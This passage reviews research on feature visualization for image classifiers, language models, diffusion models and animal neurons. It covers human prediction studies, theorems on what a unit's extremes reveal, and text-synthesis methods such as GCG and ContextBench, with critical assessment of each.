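How much synthesized images help also depends on the network. In the 2023 study, they helped people significantly more with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples than with the ordinary ResNet-50, or with any other network they were tested on except InceptionV1. This fits the idea that the noise ordinary networks add to the gradient is part of the problem. But dataset examples were much more helpful even for the robust network, so cleaner gradients alone don't make synthesized images as helpful as dataset examples.

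Another partial defence is that no single image can explain a polysemantic unit, however well the method works, and this surely accounts for some of the errors. But in the two-photograph task, people judged the same channels better with dataset examples than with synthesized images, so the dataset examples supplied much of the missing information, at least for extreme photographs. Nine photographs may show a unit's different responses more reliably than nine synthesized images do.

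None of the three experiments resembles how the Circuits researchers worked, either. The crowdworkers in the occlusion experiment spent about four to nine seconds per trial, and they could not check their first impressions against drawings or weights. An image can help researchers form good hypotheses even if people can't use it to make quick predictions well. The experiments are more relevant to the many units that researchers have looked at for a few minutes and then named.

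### Do newer images do better?

Several groups have repeated the occlusion task with better-looking images. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people to test MACO, which holds the strength of every wave in the image fixed. They compared it with the 2017 method and with no visualization, on three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the analysis included 174 of these people. They predicted significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 images, which were not significantly better than no images. The units tested were ImageNet categories, not neurons inside the network, so the result doesn't show that MACO would help with a neuron such as a curve detector.

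A pilot study by Fel and colleagues shows how much this task depends on where the patches go. The study tested 42 people with one placement, and those who saw no visualization were still right 83% of the time. Presumably they noticed which copy left the main object visible. A score of 90% with a visualization would then be little evidence that it helped, unless one also knew how people did without it.

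Görgün and colleagues used the same protocol to test VITAL, a method that matches the features of real photographs. They had 42 participants and used four category units and nine randomly selected inner units of ResNet-50. For the inner units, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. These scores are much higher than the 67% of 2021, but they report no group without visualizations, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy came from the images.

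The comparison between methods is still meaningful, though it rests on few answers. If each participant judged each of the nine units once and the answers were split equally among the methods, there were 126 answers per method, and the percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be eight answers, which is encouraging, but with only nine units the lead could easily change in a larger sample.

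In other recent studies, people rate images instead of predicting activations. In a separate study, Görgün and colleagues showed 58 people real image patches that strongly activate an inner unit and asked how well synthesized images matched them. VITAL got far more high ratings than MACO, but it uses such patches as its targets, so this mostly confirms that the method works as designed. Participants also described images of categories in their own words without being told the category, and their descriptions were much closer to the correct category with VITAL.

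Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate sets of images for 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. The raters scored how clearly each set conveyed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human raters gave EnergyDPS, which samples from a diffusion model, an average of 2.92. DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts, averaged 1.95, and MACO averaged 1.92. Clear pictures of snow would score well even for a unit that responds to huskies, so such ratings can't replace a test of prediction.

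### A flaw in the two-photograph task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on the original test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They point out that people can find the right photograph by elimination. If the weak references all show corn and so does one of the two test photographs, a person can correctly pick the other without knowing what the unit detects.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the exact middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer (1,840 trials). In the 2023 study, people shown dataset examples had been right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, the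 transformer does better than ResNet-50, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23.

Small differences between networks in the 2023 study may therefore mean little. The advantage of dataset examples over synthesized images seems more reliable. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, some trials showed no weak references, so participants could hardly answer by elimination, and dataset examples still helped more.

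Colin and colleagues propose a task with no wrong photograph to eliminate. Participants see nine dataset examples, heatmaps that mark where the feature fires in each, and a MACO image. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to fire. The score depends on how the heatmap value at that place ranks among all the pixels. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value and m is the same share for the average value, a click at or above the average scores

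s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)

For example, if the average value exceeds 60% of the pixels and the clicked value exceeds 80%, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.75. A click at the average level always scores 0.5, which makes it easier to compare networks that have concentrated heatmaps with networks that have spread-out ones. The heatmap only estimates where the feature fires, but another attribution method gave broadly the same ranking of networks.

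The study covered six vision transformers and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, to reduce the problem of one unit having several unrelated meanings. The analysis included 377 participants across this task and a second one, in which people described features in words. The median score for clicks, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86 for a standard transformer trained to classify ImageNet and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size class, including CLIP and DINOv3. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that model had the lowest score for clicks and its features got the least consistent descriptions.

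Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but the evidence is thin. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and six models are too few to distinguish such a trend from chance. The results are consistent with the 2023 study's finding that more capable models are not automatically easier to understand. The concentration of a feature's activity was a better predictor of interpretability. Models whose features fired in small, well-defined areas scored higher, perhaps because people then had something definite to look for.

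Every participant saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the synthesized image helped. Running the same clicking task with and without that image would answer this. To test whether the image isolates causes, the new photographs should also show features outside their usual surroundings.

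## What does a neuron's maximum tell us about its other responses?

The experiments with participants measured what those people learned from the images they were shown, not how much a perfect visualization could reveal to an ideal viewer. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved limits that apply even in that ideal case. They also tested whether synthesized images and photographs activate the same units inside InceptionV1.

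### Predicting a unit from its two extremes

The theorems treat a unit as a function f of an image x. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation after rescaling. Suppose someone finds exactly the image with the highest activation, x_max, and the one with the lowest, x_min, and reads off both activations. That person then has four facts about the unit:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

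The task is to predict f(x) for every other image, using any rule that turns the four facts into predictions g(x). Real visualizations provide less information than these four facts, because the search can stop at a peak below the maximum.

Proposition 1 describes a rule that always has limited error, which is to predict the midpoint for every image:

g(x) = (f_min + f_max)/2, so that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2 for every x

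If a neuron's activations range from 0 to 1, predicting 0.5 for every image is never off by more than 0.5. This prediction requires knowing the minimum and maximum activations, but not the images that produce them.

By Theorem 1, the images do not allow any better guarantee for several broad kinds of function, including neural networks. For every rule and every f of such a kind, there is a function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), and some image x for which

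|f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

A single pixel is enough to show why. Consider two functions of its brightness x:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f₂ reaches 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Someone who knows only the locations and values of these extremes must make the same prediction for both functions at x = 0.5, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. A neural network with a single ReLU can compute either function. Each function reaches one of its extremes at more than one point, but giving the flat parts a slight slope would remove these ties and hardly change the result.

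Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of predicting only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ is at its maximum, so either prediction is wrong for one of them. In general, let m be the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Unless f is constant, there is a function f′ for which the same four facts hold, and an image x such that f′(x) > m but g(x) ≤ m, or the reverse.

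Both theorems guarantee only one badly predicted input, but there can be many more. Suppose one function stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then climbs linearly to 1, while another climbs linearly to 1 by x = 0.01 and stays there. They have the same extremes but differ by 1 on 98% of inputs. Any prediction based only on the extremes has an average error of at least 0.495 for one of the two functions.

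### From a black box to a straight line

Knowing more about f might make prediction possible. Geirhos and colleagues went through a series of assumptions, from none at all to very strong ones:

| Assumption about f | Meaning | Can one predict f(x) to a chosen accuracy? | Can one tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Any function is possible | No | No |
| Neural network | Weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps compute f | No | No |
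| Trained neural network | f is the best possible fit to some dataset | No | No |
| Lipschitz | f cannot change faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| Piecewise affine | f consists of flat or evenly sloping pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | Brightening pixels never lowers f, or never raises it | No | No |
| Convex | f never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points | No | No |
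| Affine, several inputs | f is a weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | f is a straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | f is the same for every image | Yes | Yes |

The assumption about trained networks places no restriction on the dataset. For example, if we draw x at random and label it 1 with probability f₁(x), the best possible fit is f₁ itself. The "no" in this row therefore doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces functions like f₁.

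Knowing that a function is convex hardly helps to predict its other values from its minimum and maximum. The published proof shows only that the worst-case error for convex functions is at least a quarter of the range, compared with half for functions in general, but a simple example brings it close to half. On the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x is convex, and so is a function that stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both have the same minimum and maximum, but they differ by 0.99 at x = 0.99, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them.

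A limit on how fast f can change helps if it is strict enough. Suppose f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and its slope never exceeds 1.2. At x = 0.5, f can't be above 0.6, and it can't be below 0.4 or it could not reach 1 by x = 1. A prediction of 0.5 is then off by at most 0.1. If the limit is 2 or more, both f₁ and f₂ are still possible.

Units in adversarially robust networks respond less sharply to small input changes than units in ordinary networks, but probably still too sharply for a guarantee about a unit's other responses. Suppose changing every pixel value by up to 4/255, a common setting in adversarial training, could change a unit's response by at most a tenth of its range. The unit's slope could still be as high as 0.1 ÷ (4/255) ≈ 6.4.

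It may seem odd that the answer is no even for a weighted sum of two inputs. Take the functions (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 and (3x₁ + x₂)/4 on an image with two pixels:

| Image (x₁, x₂) | (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 | (3x₁ + x₂)/4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The two functions have the same minimum and maximum at the same points, but at (1, 0) the first is closer to its minimum and the second is closer to its maximum. An affine function of two inputs has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, with three unknowns. The minimum of 0 at (0, 0) gives c = 0, and the maximum of 1 at (1, 1) gives a + b = 1. Any value of a between 0 and 1 fits both measurements. A third measurement, at (1, 0), would give the value of a.

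Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair in their proof, x₁ and 1 − x₂, which disagree at (1, 1). The proof treats any affine function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable. The example in the table shows that this is false when the maximum is at (1, 1), so the two extremes are insufficient in more cases than the proof covers.

With more pixels, the best image shows the sign of each weight but not its size, because every pixel with a positive weight is fully bright and every pixel with a negative weight is black. For example, the edge unit with three weights of +1 on the left and three of −1 on the right reaches a maximum of 3. A unit with weights of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the left and −2.8, −0.1 and −0.1 on the right has the same best image and the same maximum, but it responds almost entirely to two pixels.

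This ambiguity arises because the theorems limit each pixel separately. If they limited the length of the whole image instead, the best image would be proportional to the weights, and the two functions in the table would have clearly different best images, about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.32). Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regularizer could make affine functions predictable. This would not be enough for a deep network, where a unit can also respond to something that its best image does not show.

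### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that every prediction rule does badly on some function, but not that training ever produces such a function. In an experiment, people predicted units' responses to extreme photographs better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorems, because a person's guesses may happen to suit the units tested. They argue that the same person would do worse than chance on other functions with the same extremes.

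That argument is correct, but it matters in practice only if the other functions actually occur. If every unit whose visualization shows dog heads does respond mainly to dog heads, then someone who assumes this will always be right, even though a network could contain a unit that doesn't. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn in ordinary training. They leave open how often this happens, because that depends on the training data and the learning algorithm.

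The researchers did test one prediction of the theory, that units should be easier to interpret if they behave more like weighted sums. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started activation maximization from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps, because the gradient of a weighted sum never turns. People had done better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search from a straight path, showed no relationship (0.02). The researchers call this preliminary evidence.

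Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, give more direct evidence about the typical shape of units' tuning. They studied 60 units in each of six layers of a robust ResNet50, searching a generator's images for ones that produced a chosen fraction of a unit's peak activation. Some searches started at a peak and others at random points.

Near a peak, the activation of units in late layers fell at a fairly similar rate in every direction. Among images with the same activation, the farthest from the peak image was only about 1.8 times as far away as the nearest, by a measure of visual similarity. But searches from random starts found images with the same activation much farther away, which suggests that the units have several separate peaks. In the middle layers, the peaks seemed to be better connected. If these results hold for other networks,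 a unit's best image is a reasonable guide to its responses to similar images but a poor guide to its other peaks.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and found the images that excited each neuron most and least. For many neurons, activity varied roughly linearly along an axis of image similarity between these two extremes. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the researchers found this pattern by examining responses to many other images. Once they know that a group of neurons behaves this way, they can infer much more about a neuron's other responses from its two extremes.

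However, their main analysis covers neurons with graded responses to most images, and many units in classifiers don't respond this way. The curve detector 3b:379, for example, is usually silent, so most images tie at its minimum of zero. An analyst could instead look for the lowest value before the ReLU, but *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) objects that the ReLU discards this information. For many units, then, an analyst effectively has only the maximum.

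However, analysts of neural networks usually have much more than two images. Anyone who can compute a visualization can also run the network on a new image and read off the activation, so prediction matters for claims about whole groups of images. The weights and intermediate activations can help support such claims. In the two-pixel example, reading the weights immediately distinguishes the functions.

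Additional peak images are a less reliable guide to a neuron's other responses than images that test a specific hypothesis, such as Cammarata's drawn curves. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently close to them. The same applies to the top dataset examples. Images that test a hypothesis cover responses between the extremes, though they cannot rule out every other function.

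### Do photographs and visualizations activate the same units?

The similarity check in *Don't trust your eyes* uses an actual trained network, InceptionV1. If a visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the network's category outputs because the training labels specify what each output should detect.

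They chose ten categories at random and made ten visualizations for each with the 2017 recipe. In each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images by rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put the activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. There were three kinds of pair:

- two photographs from the same category, with an average correlation of s_same
- two photographs from different categories, with an average of s_diff
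- a photograph and a visualization of the same category, with an average of s_vis

The normalized score for a layer is

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.21 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The score is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so the visualization is barely more similar to the cat photographs than an airplane photograph is.

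Through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the score was close to zero, meaning that a cat visualization resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of other things. In the last third, the similarity increased. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The rise near the end is only weak support for the visualizations, because the search that produces them raises the category's score, and the last layers feed directly into that score.

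The researchers used photographs from two other collections to test whether any unusual image would fail. One collection had the same categories as ImageNet but was harder for classifiers, and the other contained only objects outside those categories. In both, photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. But these images were all photographs, and synthesized images may be much further from the training data.

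Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. There is good evidence that the visualizations reach a high category score through intermediate activations quite different from those that natural images produce. It is less clear that the visualizations show the wrong features.

The comparison weights all units equally, including those that don't affect the category. Suppose 50 of a layer's 500 channels matter for recognizing cats. A visualization could activate those 50 exactly as photographs do and still get a low score because its odd colours affect the other 450. The comparison also treats each position in the image separately, so a visualization with scattered cat parts may match poorly even if it activates the right channels. A fairer test would average each channel over all positions and weight it by its contribution to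 the category.

Shared backgrounds also distort the score. Two photographs of cows on grass will both activate the units for grass, so a visualization that correctly left out the grass would score lower. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a realistic picture of a cow on grass passes the check without revealing that the unit responds only to the grass. They therefore regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable method, though the first example suggests that it may not always be necessary.

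The experiment also tests only one visualization method, on the category outputs of one network. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it, and its visualization might match photographs better.

### Later methods and the check

*Feature Accentuation* used a version of the check on images that start from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The search maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

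where a(x) is the target's activation, h(x) is the list of activations in an earlier layer, and λ controls how closely the image must match the photograph in that layer. Conventional visualizations again did poorly. With a moderate λ, the new images were on average even more similar to photographs of the category than those photographs were to each other.

The method has an advantage on this test because it starts with a photograph and penalizes changes to that photograph's intermediate activations. An image can also score higher than real photographs without being especially accurate. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part that the whole category shares and an independent part of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image with only the shared part has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each photograph. Images therefore score higher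 on this test when they contain what is typical of the category, including any scenery its photographs share. *Feature Accentuation* also notes that an image may need to depart from its starting photograph to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant, and the penalty discourages such departures.

Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for VITAL, their feature-matching method. They plotted activations from the layer just before ResNet50's output in two dimensions for five dog breeds. The 2017 method's images for all five breeds were at a single point, away from every photograph. VITAL's images were in the middle of the photographs of the correct breed. So were those of DeepInversion, another method that uses feature statistics, although it was hard to recognize a dog in them. An image can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs and still be of little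 use to a person.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. Under this advice, an image full of curves is a good reason to test whether a unit detects curves, but researchers then have to use the drawings and weights to confirm the hypothesis. Olah and his co-authors made a similar point in 2017, writing that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

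Geirhos and colleagues showed that people can build networks whose visualizations don't match how the networks behave on photographs. A regulator therefore can't rely on visualizations to check a network that someone else trained. They recommend that cooperative researchers combine visualizations with dataset examples and other methods, and run the similarity check on every new visualization method.

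*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity, also warns against inferring what a brain region encodes from images more extreme than anything natural. For a region that responds to faces, the image with the highest activation was not the one that looked most like a face. The paper recommends looking at the results of several searches and choosing a representative image. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a known preference for faces, but using it to test that preference would be circular, because the person choosing the image already expects to see a face.

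## Does the method work on language models, image generators and living brains?

Researchers usually explain a unit in a language model by searching a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most. These passages can mislead even more than photographs do for image classifiers, which is a good reason to synthesize text instead. But activation maximization changes an image slightly at every step, and text can't be changed this way because it is made of discrete tokens.

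### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that made it highest. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each source of text suggested a clear concept, but the concept differed between sources. Those from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

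To find out how common this is, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random selections. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each. Since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, a clear theme in the top examples is poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent that theme.

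Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, so their top sentences come from different places. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within a region, so the top ten often share a subject regardless of what the direction measures. Third, people see patterns that may not be there. In 38% of the random selections, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not.

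Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common tokens tested, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in all four text collections, far more than chance would produce. Within a single collection, the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most of these relationships depended on the text used to find them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets. Synthesizing text might also help, because the search can go beyond the sentences in any one collection. But it would not solve the whole problem, because if neuron 221 really responds to songs, dates and pockets, a single best sentence may show only one of them.

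### Why text has no small steps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then does ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to an embedding is easy to compute. The search can change a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51, but if it moves the embedding of "cat" slightly along the gradient, the resulting list of numbers belongs to no token. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens.

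One option is to let the input be something other than a word. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this for 924 neurons in BERT, without any regularizer. The optimized inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best single word for each neuron reached only 1.3.

These inputs were not close to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most, so replacing the input with the nearest word would have given the wrong answer.

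Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explaining a neuron by the word that activates it most is unfaithful, since that word produces only about 3% of the neuron's potential activation. This seems too strong. The other 97% requires optimized inputs that BERT never receives in normal use, so it may be equivalent to the noise that appears when an image is optimized without a regularizer. Their experiment also allowed only one word at a time, so a neuron that responds to phrases would look weak. They did get inputs close to real words when they maximized 250 to 450 neurons together, which suggests that BERT spreads the representation of a word over many neurons.

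### Mixtures that turn into words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, let the search begin with mixtures of words and gradually forced it to choose. Each position in the text starts as a set of probabilities p over the vocabulary, and the model receives the corresponding weighted average of embeddings. The probabilities can change smoothly, so gradient ascent works. At every step, the program replaces them with

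p′ = softmax[(log p + g) / τ]

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, a mixture of 60% "horse" and 40% "motorbike" stays the same at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it becomes about 98% "horse" and 2% "motorbike". The noise sometimes favours "motorbike" instead, so the search also tries the less likely word. This technique is called the Gumbel softmax.

The researchers tested it on a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One part predicted the next word of a caption, and the other predicted what the scene looked like. In both parts, the synthesized five-word sequences activated units significantly more than the best sequences from the captions did.

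One unit in the part that predicted words supported the word "race". The sequence from the captions that activated it most, at 9.5, mentioned a finish line and a horse. The synthesized sequence reached 13.3 and mentioned both horses and motorcycles. In the part that predicted scenes, the synthesized sequences rarely contained words like "a" and "with". The best captions contained them only because nearly all captions do. Optimization is supposed to have the same advantage for images.

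The method did not scale well. Attempts to use the Gumbel softmax on BERT, a much larger model, were unsuccessful.

### Swapping tokens

Later methods keep the text made of real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. The basic algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on prompts that make chatbots produce objectionable content. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to maximize units inside a model:

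1. Start with several random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much placing that token there would help.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a shortlisted one.
5. Run the model on all the copies, keep the best, and go back to step 2.

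Step 5 is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a swap is a large one.

If activation is the only goal, this search usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a fluency penalty:

L(t) = a(t) − λH(t)

Here a(t) is the activation for prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. For 12-token pieces of ordinary text, H averages 3.7. The researchers count a prompt as reasonably ordinary if H is below 6.

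Two prompts for the same neuron show how λ affects the choice. One contains the phrase "so for example" and has an activation of 7.3 and a cross-entropy of 3.5. The other is partly gibberish and has an activation of 10.2 and a cross-entropy of 8.2. The second scores higher only if λ is below about 0.6. The best λ varies between neurons, so the program runs with eight values at once and returns a range of prompts from fluent to strange.

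One neuron in layer 10 of the open language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce an example. Prompts synthesized to activate it included "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". They also included unnatural combinations such as "ie for example", which a search of real text would be unlikely to find. These combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. At the same level of fluency, the synthesized prompts activated the neuron somewhat more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text.

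The results were less impressive elsewhere. For a neuron in layer 3, the prompts again beat the best dataset example, but they had no obvious common theme. For random directions in the model, synthesis easily beat a search of 100 million tokens when any text was allowed. When the prompts had to be reasonably fluent, the dataset search did slightly better, so much of the extra activation came from strange text.

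The search also gets stuck easily. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below about 5, this neuron responds to many unrelated things, so a researcher who ran the search only once could have explained it wrongly. The search gets stuck partly because some words consist of two tokens. Replacing either token alone ruins the word, so a program that can change only one token at a time may have no path to a better word.

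### Newer methods for text

Two more recent studies address this weakness and use sparse-autoencoder features as targets instead of neurons. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) let a second language model change several tokens at once. Their most successful version periodically freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and a random selection of others, then has the second model rewrite the rest.

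They tested 205 features from two open models and counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. This version beat the top dataset examples on 97% of the features for which it could be compared, and the basic method of Thompson and colleagues did so on 95%. Prompts that GPT-4o wrote from a description of each feature and its top examples beat them on only 17%. The upper limit of 9 is high. Thompson and colleagues considered text ordinary only below 6, though they measured cross-entropy with a different model.

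For a few features, the synthesized text corrected a specific mistake, which is better evidence for synthesis than the averages are. The top dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature mostly fired on the number "1", but its automatic description was misleading, and GPT-4o produced poor prompts because it followed that description.

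Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, instead improved the starting point. Their program grows prompts from single tokens by adding likely continuations, then starts swapping tokens. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variations of one early success can't replace all the others. On 486 features of the model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of features and a higher activation than the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79%.

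The two studies got different results for the older methods. Thompson's method beat GCG on 92% of features in ContextBench but on only 37% in the ADAPT study. ContextBench discarded most of GCG's prompts as not fluent enough, while the ADAPT study compared raw activations and gave GCG six independent attempts. The best method therefore depends on how much fluency matters.

Fluency may matter less for understanding a feature than one would expect. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author, to judge prompts for 60 features. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make the prompts significantly easier to interpret, and it lowered activations on a set of difficult features. GCG's prompts were generally clearer when they activated the feature more, with a correlation of 0.65. Nearly all the prompts that activated a feature more than the top dataset example did were interpretable.

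This differs from images, where the strongest activations often come from noise. A likely reason is that the vocabulary already acts as a regularizer. A text search can combine tokens in strange ways, but each token appeared in training, whereas an image search can produce patterns that no photograph contains.

The ratings are biased, though, because a prompt had to match the dataset examples to get the highest score, and the raters saw those examples along with an explanation written by the authors. A prompt that revealed something the dataset had missed could not get full marks. The test shows that synthesis often recovers what dataset examples show, but it provides little evidence about whether synthesis can correct them.

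All these methods need a new search for every unit. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) instead fine-tunes a copy of a language model to take any direction as input and write text that activates it. Training needs no labels, because the text can be run through the original model to measure how strongly it activates the direction. The fine-tuned copy is a learned prior for text, so, as with image generators, some of what it produces may reflect its own tendencies rather than the direction.

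### Features of an image generator

A diffusion model removes noise over many time steps. A feature may do different things early and late in this process, so what activates it can vary by time step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, synthesized inputs for sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each feature, they chose up to three time steps at which it was often among the most active and ran a separate search for each step.

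The search adjusts the compressed version of the image, z, that the model works with. At a given time step, the model expects a certain amount of noise, so the program can add it before each run:

z_noisy = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is fresh random noise, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 for an almost finished image toward 0 for pure noise. At ᾱ = 0.25, for example, the model receives 0.5z + 0.87ε. Adding the noise improved some images and made others worse, so the researchers tried each feature with and without noise and kept the better result.

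The clearest success was feature 9984. Its images showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every time step tested. The dataset examples had the same diagonal composition but no common object or texture, so a person looking only at those examples could easily miss the diagonal. Images for other features showed roses, cables and the foam of waterfalls. Maximizing single channels of the layer instead mostly produced mixtures, such as fragments of eyes, paws and feathers.

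The method partly failed on feature 10331. At two of its three time steps, the images showed a human figure, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, they were plain and the activation reached only 1.8. The activation was highest at the time step where the feature was active least often of the three, so choosing time steps by how often a feature is active can miss the ones that give the best images.

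The search also depended on its starting image. It produced only noise for every feature tested when it started from random noise. The researchers therefore started from an image that the diffusion model had generated while they artificially boosted the same feature. For feature 9984, this starting image had no clear diagonal, so the search must have added the one in the final image. But for another feature, strong boosting already produced flowers, and the final image also showed flowers, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed.

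The researchers judged the images by eye, including when they chose the settings. The image for feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger regularization turned it into cables, which matched the dataset examples. Cables may well be the right interpretation, but if agreement with the dataset examples helped the researchers choose the settings, it can't also be independent confirmation. An easy independent test of the diagonal feature would be to draw simple diagonal and horizontal strokes, add the appropriate noise, and compare the activations.

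### Showing the images to animals

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with fixed sets of stimuli. Nguyen and colleagues mention a well-known human neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry, a preference nobody could have found without including her in the experiment. Synthesizing images could remove this limit, but nobody knows all the connections in a living brain, so researchers can't calculate a neuron's gradient directly. In 2019, three groups found ways around this and tested their images on real neurons.

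In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded how neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice responded to natural images, and trained a network to predict those responses. They then generated images by activation maximization on the network and showed them to the same mice. These images excited the neurons more than control images did. Many contained corners, curves or checkerboards rather than the simple striped patches expected from the standard description of this area.

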